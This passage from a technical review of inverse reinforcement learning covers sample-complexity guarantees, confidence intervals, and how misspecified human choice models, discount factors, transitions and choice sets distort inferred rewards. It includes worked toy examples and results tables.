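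With deterministic transitions and a demonstrator that follows the model, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions there can be a gap, because min-max IRL has to average out the effect of those transitions on the demonstrations. For the one-choice animal, min-max IRL has an expected weighted squared error of about 2.04/n, while maximum likelihood, which ignores the transitions, achieves 1/n, so min-max IRL needs about twice as much data to reach the same error.

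Maximum likelihood is easy to compute with one weight, but in general its loss is not convex when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical when transitions are random, even in small finite problems.

### The smallest reward that fits

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, allow much more flexible rewards. Their target is the unique reward in the identified set with the smallest mean square over the situations and actions in the demonstrator's long-run behaviour. To estimate it, they clone the demonstrator's policy, start from λ log π(a | s), and add the shaping term that minimises this mean square.

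With more data, the estimate gets closer to the smallest reward that fits the behaviour, whether or not that is the demonstrator's true reward. In the two-state world, the smallest reward predicts 73 percent staying after the switch breaks, but the true reward may be A, which predicts 80 percent, or B, which predicts 62 percent. Belomestny and colleagues call the smallest reward a "canonical representative" of the rewards that fit, and do not claim to recover the demonstrator's own reward.

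The data are N consecutive steps of one long run. Nearby steps are correlated, so the run carries about as much information as N/τ independent observations, where τ is the time it takes for the process to become nearly independent of its starting state. The proof also requires every candidate policy to give each action at least some minimum probability, because the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate.

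If a limited number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error of the reward falls as τ/N, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for the cloned policy. Choosing the best shaping term is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, so it cannot magnify the error from cloning the policy.

If the observer assumes only that the soft Q-values are smooth functions of D continuous state variables, the squared error falls as N^(−2m/(2m + D)), where the smoothness m is roughly the number of well-behaved derivatives. The table shows how far the squared error would fall with a hundred times as much data when m = 2.

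| State variables | Exponent | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 40 times |
| 4 | 1/2 | 10 times |
| 20 | 1/6 | 2.2 times |

Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can avoid this slowdown in general. Their bound covers rewards with a known, fixed shaping function, which is a slightly different problem from estimating the smallest reward.

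These rates assume an exact projection, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's long-run distribution over states. For an observer who knows neither, Belomestny and colleagues approximate functions of the state with p basis functions and find the coefficients by processing a second, independent log one transition at a time. The bound for this version is much looser. One term is the cloning error multiplied by a constant that depends on the basis and by 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9 and 100 million for γ = 0.99. Adding basis functions reduces the approximation error but can increase the constant. The theorem shows that the procedure works in the long run, but the bound is unlikely to be informative for realistic logs.

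### Confidence intervals

A convergence rate describes how fast an error shrinks but not how large it is in a particular dataset. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the difference in value between two policies. In the demonstrator's own environment, the log-policy is enough to determine this difference.

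Cloning the policy with a flexible classifier and plugging the result into the formula gives a biased estimate, because flexible classifiers introduce some bias to reduce variance. An interval around this estimate may be centred away from the true value.

The paper adds a correction that removes most of the bias. Suppose the animal makes a single choice and the observer wants the value of always crossing, with the log-policy as the reward. The animal crosses with probability 67.9 percent, so the true value is log 0.679 = −0.387. A classifier trained on one part of the data estimates this probability at 65 percent, so the plug-in estimate is log 0.65 = −0.431. To compute the correction, the observer divides the frequency of crossing in the other part of the data by the classifier's probability and subtracts 1. If that frequency is also 67.9 percent, the correction is 0.679/0.65 − 1 = 0.045.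 Adding it to the plug-in estimate gives −0.386, which reduces the error from 0.044 to 0.001.

The correction cancels the error to first order, leaving roughly its square. When there are many steps, the estimator weights this correction by how often the new policy would visit each state, and adds a similar correction for errors in the Q-values. The remaining bias consists of products of two errors. If each error falls faster than n^(−1/4), the products fall faster than 1/√n, and the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value. For n = 10,000, the estimated inputs can have errors of up to about 0.1 while the final error is about 0.01.

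The theorem also requires a known discount factor, a minimum probability for every action, and a demonstrator that follows the softmax model. Under these conditions, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

The simulations had two continuous state variables and four actions, with 300 datasets of each size. The two targets were the value of a fixed policy and the value of a softmax agent that re-plans in a changed choice environment.

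| Target | n | Plug-in bias | Corrected bias | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Re-planning agent | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Re-planning agent | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Re-planning agent | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

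For the fixed policy, the plug-in bias grew with the sample size and ended up larger than the estimate's standard deviation of 0.048. The corrected intervals were somewhat too narrow for smaller samples and about right with 10,000 trajectories.

The paper then applies the method to 731 episodes of illness among employed Americans in 1987. Each day, the person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. If people could not see a doctor in the first three days, the estimated number of discounted visits would fall by 0.225 (interval 0.198 to 0.251, for γ = 0.9). The paper also applies the method to 2,104 couples' choices about contraception. Removing sterilisation would barely change the discounted number of births (−0.006, interval −0.018 to 0.006), because most couples would switch to temporary methods.

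The estimated changes in value are harder to interpret because this value leaves out the entropy bonus, or equivalently the private shocks. In both cases, it appears to rise when people lose an option, by 0.383 for the doctor's visits (interval 0.310 to 0.455). Suppose someone sees a doctor one day in ten, with no effect on later days. Banning visits raises the average log-policy reward from −0.33 to −0.11, because it removes an action with a low reward. But the person's soft value, which includes the private reasons for going, falls from 0 to −0.11. The positive estimates therefore don't show that the restrictions would make anyone better off.

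The intervals also exclude uncertainty about the assumptions. With the reward of working without a doctor's visit set to zero, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit at the start of an illness is 0.18 (interval −0.08 to 0.43) if γ is 0.9 and 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) if γ is 0.99. These intervals barely overlap. Changing the zero-reward assumption could also change the estimate, and more data would not help with either problem.

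### The comparison with cloning

If the observer only wants to imitate the demonstrator, behavioural cloning has an equally fast guarantee. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider an observer who picks the most likely policy from a finite class Π that contains the demonstrator's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over trajectories is at most

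2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

This distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are a trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. It lies between 0 and 2. For a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.34 with 100 trajectories and 0.0034 with 10,000.

The bound applies to whole trajectories, so it already accounts for small mistakes that lead to larger ones. It does not explicitly depend on the length of the task, although longer tasks may need a larger class of policies. With one trajectory the bound is 34, far above the maximum of 2, so it is consistent with the robot experiments in which cloning a single demonstration failed.

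Inferring a reward does not make the error shrink faster with n than cloning the policy does. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, IRL and cloning both have an error of order d/n when transitions are deterministic, where d is the number of reward weights for IRL and of policy parameters for cloning. The better choice is the one with fewer parameters. Rust's model of Harold Zurcher has two cost parameters, while a table of replacement probabilities up to 315,000 miles needs more than 60, one for each band of 5,000 miles. On this count, the table would need over 30 times as much data for the same guarantee. If no reward in the observer's class produces the demonstrator's policy, cloning is better, provided that the policy can be described with few parameters.

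Neither guarantee applies to a new environment. In the original environment, a small Hellinger distance also limits how much reward the clone can lose, for any reward function.

The guarantees below use different units, where n is the number of trajectories, N is the number of logged steps or transitions, and T is the number of iterations. A squared error of order 1/n corresponds to an error of order 1/√n.

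| Method | Main assumptions | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-loop maximum likelihood (Zeng and colleagues) | Smooth reward; access to the environment | Squared gradient, to zero; loss, to its global optimum if the reward is linear | Squared gradient below ε in order 1/ε² rounds |
| Model-free single loop (*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*) | Access to a simulator | Demonstrator's shortfall under the reward; distance between policies | Order 1/ε² samples; order 1/ε⁴ samples |
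| GLADIUS (Kang and colleagues) | True anchor reward; networks that can represent the solution and respond well to training | Soft Q-function, and so the true reward | 1/√N plus T^(−1/4) |
| BiCQL-ML (Park) | Each round brings any two rewards closer, which is false for flexible rewards | A reward that fits, dependent on the starting point | None established for flexible rewards |
| Min-max IRL (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | Linear reward; no flat directions; fixed end time | Trajectory-level divergence; squared weight error in the Hessian norm | 1/n |
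| Least-squares reconstruction (Belomestny and colleagues) | Run that forgets its start; minimum action probability | Squared distance to the smallest reward that fits | 1/N with few parameters; N^(−2m/(2m + D)) for smooth Q-values |
| Corrected estimates (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*) | Known γ; minimum action probability; ingredients that converge fast enough | Differences in policy value; normalised rewards | 1/√n, with valid intervals |
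| Behavioural cloning (Foster and colleagues) | Finite policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy | Squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions | 1/n |

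## When the demonstrator does not follow the model

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator follows the observer's choice model, but people don't. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from people differ observably from data simulated with the standard models. Since no model of human choice will be exactly right, an observer needs to know whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward.

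### What robustness requires

Let f be the choice model the observer assumes and g the one the demonstrator follows, where each maps a reward to a policy. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f robust to g, with tolerance ε, if every such R′ is within distance ε of R. They also require that the error stay within ε when the demonstrator does follow f, that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f and g differ. The definition is worst-case and assumes unlimited data, so f is not robust to g if even one pair of rewards with f(R′) = g(R) is more than ε apart.

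The definition needs a distance between rewards, and Euclidean distance is a poor choice because it doesn't reflect how similarly two rewards rank policies. In the two-patch example, suppose the bare patch is worth 0. Berry rewards of 1 and 100 then rank all policies the same way despite being 99 apart, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart but rank them in opposite ways.

Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which they compute in three steps:

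1. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping or by S′-redistribution (changes that leave the average over next states the same), pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters. A reward of zero stays at zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. It also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is true, up to a constant.

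For a single choice between tea, coffee and juice, the first step subtracts the average reward. The rewards of someone who likes only tea (1, 0, 0) are then 0.5 away from those of someone who likes tea and coffee equally (1, 1, 0). Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

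### Which mistakes each model tolerates

The 2023 paper uses two simpler tests. The weaker test is whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger is whether the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

| Observer's assumption | Demonstrators for whom the optimal policies come out right | Demonstrators for whom the whole ranking comes out right |
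|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only optimal ones | None guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational ones with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some others, with no simple description | Maximum causal entropy ones with any β |

A single lapse is enough to mislead an observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal, as in the earlier log of 100 choices. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best action, provided the demonstrator chooses it most often.

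For example, Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary between states, since people are more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose the animal has a β of 3 among the berries and 1 in the bare patch, but the observer assumes 1 everywhere. Leaving the berries and staying in the bare patch are both mistakes, and each loses the animal 0.75 in value. The observer infers a loss of 2.25 for leaving the berries and 0.75 for staying in the bare patch. The observer still infers the right optimal policy, but an observer who could prevent only one of these mistakes would wrongly think that leaving the berries was the obvious one to prevent.

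Maximum causal entropy demonstrators can fail even the weaker test, because the entropy bonus may make a slightly worse action the most likely one if it leads to more options. Skalse and Abate conclude that the maximum causal entropy model's robustness lies between that of the other two. This ranking is a judgement about which mistakes are natural, not a count of the policies allowed under each model. For each reward, their general condition allows one policy for every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies. This holds for both softmax models, and the only difference is that the policies allowed under the Boltzmann-rational model are easier to describe.

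None of the three models passes even the weaker test if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. The 2024 paper showed that a nearly right discount factor does not guarantee a similar ranking of policies, although the 2023 paper had suggested that it would presumably give one.

### Small errors in the discount factor

The 2024 paper proves that no tolerance below 0.5 is achievable for any two different discount factors, however close. The theorem holds for every choice model that is unaffected by potential shaping, including all three standard ones, in every environment where actions affect the next state. The proof uses a shaping term so large that even a slight mismatch between the discount factors outweighs everything else.

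Suppose a person can borrow 90.5 now and repay 100 one step later, or decline. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.90, the loan is worth 90.5 − 90 = 0.5 to them, so they borrow 62 percent of the time. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91, so any reward that fits the behaviour must make the loan worth 0.5 at 0.91. But under the true reward, the loan is worth 90.5 − 91 = −0.5 at 0.91. If 0.91 is the right discount factor for judging the person's interests, because their extra impatience is a bias, then the observer ranks the two options backwards, and the STARC distance is 1.

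Judging the loan at the person's own rate of 0.90 doesn't remove the problem. A reward of −90.5 now and +100 later also fits the behaviour at 0.91, and it makes the loan worth −0.5 at 0.90. But the observer would have to pick a rather strange reward for this to happen.

These reversals require payments about 200 times as large as the net gain. If the error in the discount factor were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the payments would have to be ten times larger. When the observer knows more about the reward, the error in the inferred reward can be small. If the animal's reward depends only on the patch, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.81 instead of 0.8 infers a berry reward of 0.98 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the possible rewards as a way around their theorem, but warn that the true reward must remain among them. Discount factors are also hard to determine in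 practice, since published estimates for people vary widely.

### Wrong transitions and slightly wrong policies

A matching theorem covers transition probabilities and applies to any choice model whose predictions S′-redistribution doesn't change. In Skalse and Abate's example, the demonstrator moves on a slippery grid, where each move goes in the chosen direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for every step with a rightward component, while another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right, with the opposite values for leftward steps in both cases. Both rewards average 1 when the demonstrator tries to go right, and they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery can't tell them apart from that behaviour, even though on a grid without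 slipping the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

The third theorem concerns small changes to the observed policy, whatever their cause. If the choice model is continuous, as both softmax models are, arbitrarily small changes can push the error in the inferred reward above any tolerance below 1. The simplest example is a demonstrator that is nearly indifferent between its options. With β = 1, an animal crosses 50.02 percent of the time if berries are worth 0.001 and 49.98 percent if they are worth −0.001. The policies are almost identical, but the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

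Sufficiently small changes to the policy cause only small errors in the inferred reward if the observer can rule out both very weak and very strong preferences, measured by the size of the reward that remains after removing shaping and redistribution. Fixing the reward's Euclidean size is not enough, because a reward of that size can consist almost entirely of shaping and express only a tiny preference. For demonstrators with clear but imperfectly followed preferences, the theorem is therefore less worrying than the two about discounting and transitions.

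### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a negative result. For continuous actions and any given log, they construct a demonstrator whose choice probabilities are very close to the assumed model's but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the log, so they consider it unlikely in practice.

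Their positive result bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters:

E[squared error] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities)

The average is over the states the demonstrator visits, and only the true reward counts. This is a bound on the squared error, like the 1/n rates for min-max IRL.

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards by at least c everywhere. Roughly, this means that raising a parameter must not make an action less likely and then more likely again.

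For the animal that makes one choice in the bare patch, c depends on which berry rewards the observer considers possible. If they lie between −1 and 1, 2/c is 16. If they lie between −5 and 5, it is 158. If they have no limit, no positive c exists, so there is no bound. In longer tasks the assumption can fail, as it does in the two-step task that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used to show that the likelihood loss need not be convex, even though the demonstrator there follows the maximum causal entropy model. Hong and colleagues give another counterexample, a simple navigation problem.

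They also bound the divergence itself when the demonstrator has the wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the transitions. With discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

For four actions, R_max = 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9. A demonstrator who always took an action with a probability of one in a thousand under the model would have a divergence of only 6.9, so the bound rules out very little here.

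Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure errors with the Euclidean distance, assume that only one reward fits the data best, and leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical problems. The loan illustrates the first two objections. Behaviour determines only the loan's net value, so many pairs of payments fit equally well. If the observer already knows the repayment, only one reward fits, and the observer infers a payment of 91.5 instead of 90.5. This Euclidean error is about 1 percent, but it reverses the advice when the rate is 0.91.

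The two results are compatible. The bound is useful when the reward has a few unknown parameters, the data determine them, and small errors in the estimates do little harm. Skalse and Abate's theorems on discounting and transitions apply when the reward is flexible enough to hide large amounts of shaping or redistribution.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are of the first kind, and the only unknown is the value of a distant goal. In three gridworlds, the agent could head for this goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small differences from the assumed model led to small errors in the goal's inferred value.

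Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations of Lunar Lander from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a clone on these demonstrations and used it as the demonstrator. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. As they moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play to the clone, the error fell without jumping. The absence of jumps is the informative finding, because the error had to be small at the end, where the model and the demonstrator were the same policy.

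### Biased demonstrators

Real people's true rewards are usually unknown, so it is hard to check what an observer infers about them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated biased demonstrators by changing parts of the Bellman equation. Some demonstrators overestimated their control over chance events, some were too optimistic, some considered only the near future, and some weighted losses more heavily than gains. Each acted in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. The observer computed the exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards from up to 30 observed actions.

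When the observer wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10, the posterior could be worse than the prior, because the observer had become confident in the wrong rewards. For instance, a short-sighted agent may take a small nearby reward because it never considers a larger one further away. The observer then concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the smaller one.

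In many cases, an observer who knew the type of the demonstrator's bias but was wrong about its strength still inferred the reward much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more than a rational one if the observer knows the bias. Every bias except the one about gains and losses had this effect at some strength. They saw the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver with one of four possible rewards planned a limited number of steps ahead. The log loss in the table is the negative log of the posterior probability of the true reward. Without any data, it would be 1.39.

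| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of a separate point estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.38 | 0.350 |

With a planning horizon of seven, the driver merged similarly under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. With shorter horizons, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed that preference to the observer. Softmax errors are also informative because they too depend on the reward.

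### Options the demonstrator never considered

An observer can have the right rule for how people choose and still be wrong about which options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper one. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. Repeated purchases will only strengthen this conclusion.

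Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch on four gridworlds containing lava and a goal, running 24 trials for each kind. Regret is the reward a robot loses because the observer assumed the wrong set of options, so negative regret means the mistake increased the reward.

| Observer's assumed options | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the real ones | In both sets | 0.04 |
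| More than the real ones | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Partly different | In both sets | −0.001 |
| More than the real ones | Not available to the demonstrator | 0.23 |
| Partly different | Not available to the demonstrator | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, and the high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases, the demonstrator chose the best of a bad set of options, but the observer assumed a different set in which that choice was the worst. The observer therefore inferred roughly the opposite of the true reward, for example that the demonstrator wanted long paths through lava.

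The first two rows mirror each other because the demonstrator would pick the same option from either set, so swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version.

They suggest that observers assume a large set of options to avoid the error in the last row. But the peanut mistake belongs in the fourth row, where the observer assumes too many options. If a shopper noticed only one packet, an observer can't infer anything about their taste in packaging from the purchase.

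Route-choice researchers have this problem too, because they see which road a driver took but not which ones the driver considered. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a flexible reward function can fit the effects of unavailable options, measurement errors and congestion as if they were preferences. A model that predicts routes well may therefore assign a low reward to a road that drivers avoided only because it was closed.

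### Habits

The standard models treat errors as independent. If someone takes a slower route to work on Monday, their chance of taking it on Tuesday is the same as before. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people are more consistent than this, because of habits, lasting biases and limited attention. They apply the softmax to whole policies instead of actions:

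P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected return of the policy)

In this model, the person draws one policy and keeps to it. After four days on the slower route, the model predicts that they will probably take it again on the fifth. The standard model still predicts the faster route if the reward is known.

Habits greatly reduce how much an observer can learn from repeated behaviour. In the earlier example with three candidate rewards, the animal crosses 50, 60 or 90 percent of the time, depending on how much it likes berries. Suppose it stays in the bare patch ten times in a row. In an extreme version of the policy model, the animal makes one choice with these probabilities and then repeats it for ever.

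| Candidate reward | Posterior with independent choices | Posterior with one habitual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 50% |
| Weak taste for berries | 10% | 40% |
| Strong taste for berries | About 1 in 10 million | 10% |

With independent choices, ten stays all but rule out a strong taste. If they are a habit, they count as only one observation.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on data from people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes. It predicted their actions far better than Boltzmann rationality, and about as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on much more human data. In some environments, Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than a random baseline. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that their model will also improve reward inference, but the experiment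 didn't measure this because the reward was already known.

### Learning the choice model as well

If assuming the wrong choice model is dangerous, an obvious remedy is to infer the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle both. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. Any reward can explain any policy if the planner is free to vary. For the animal that crosses to the berries and stays there, the explanations include:

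| How the animal plans | What it wants |
|---|---|
| It picks the best plan | Berries |
| It picks the worst plan | To avoid berries |
| It considers only the immediate reward | To cross when in the bare patch and to stay when in the berry patch |
| It does the same thing whatever it wants | Nothing |

Watching the animal in more environments won't necessarily reveal its reward function. In every environment, an animal that hates berries and always picks the worst plan behaves exactly like one that loves berries and always picks the best plan.

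In science, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running any planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short addition to a program for the policy turns it into one of the degenerate pairs in the last two rows of the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
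3. A sensible account of a person is more complex, because it also has to specify which of their actions are mistakes.

A degenerate pair can compress behaviour in the same way as a sensible account, which can explain thousands of actions with a few goals. The pair's program can contain the sensible account, use it to compute the policy, and then attribute no goals to the person.

The reversed pair, with the worst plan and the opposite reward, is only slightly more complex than the sensible one. If the reversal took ten extra bits, a prior that halves the probability for each bit would still make the sensible pair about 1,000 times more probable. The degenerate pairs are a bigger problem because the simplicity prior makes them more probable than the sensible pair. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and Armstrong and Mindermann have to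 assume a "reasonable" one. Still, they make a good case that simplicity alone is not enough to identify what a person wants.

They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as a reasonable reward or a reasonable planner. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. Economists and IRL researchers already make a strong one, which Rawat and Rust describe as the assumption that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Other researchers have relaxed this a little, for example by inferring a person's preferences together with biases, such as short-sightedness, from a fixed list.

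Another approach is to learn the bias from other tasks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning across many similar tasks, then used it to infer rewards. This also requires assuming either that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Known rewards can rule out the reversed pair. If the observer knows that the animal wants water in one task and sees it walk to the water, the animal is not picking the worst plan there, but the observer still has to assume that the animal plans the same way in the other tasks. The method performed only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network, which planned less reliably than an exact algorithm.

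Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other data, such as people's choices between pairs of outcomes, and using algorithms designed to tolerate errors in the transition model. Asking people directly could also help. The loan in the earlier example would be much less of a problem if the borrower could say how much they dreaded the repayment. But answers and comparisons are behaviour too, so an observer still needs a model of how they relate to the reward. Chan and colleagues make this point about experiments that rely on people's reports of their own rewards. If the experimenters are wrong about the biases in those reports, they will also be wrong about whether their method works.
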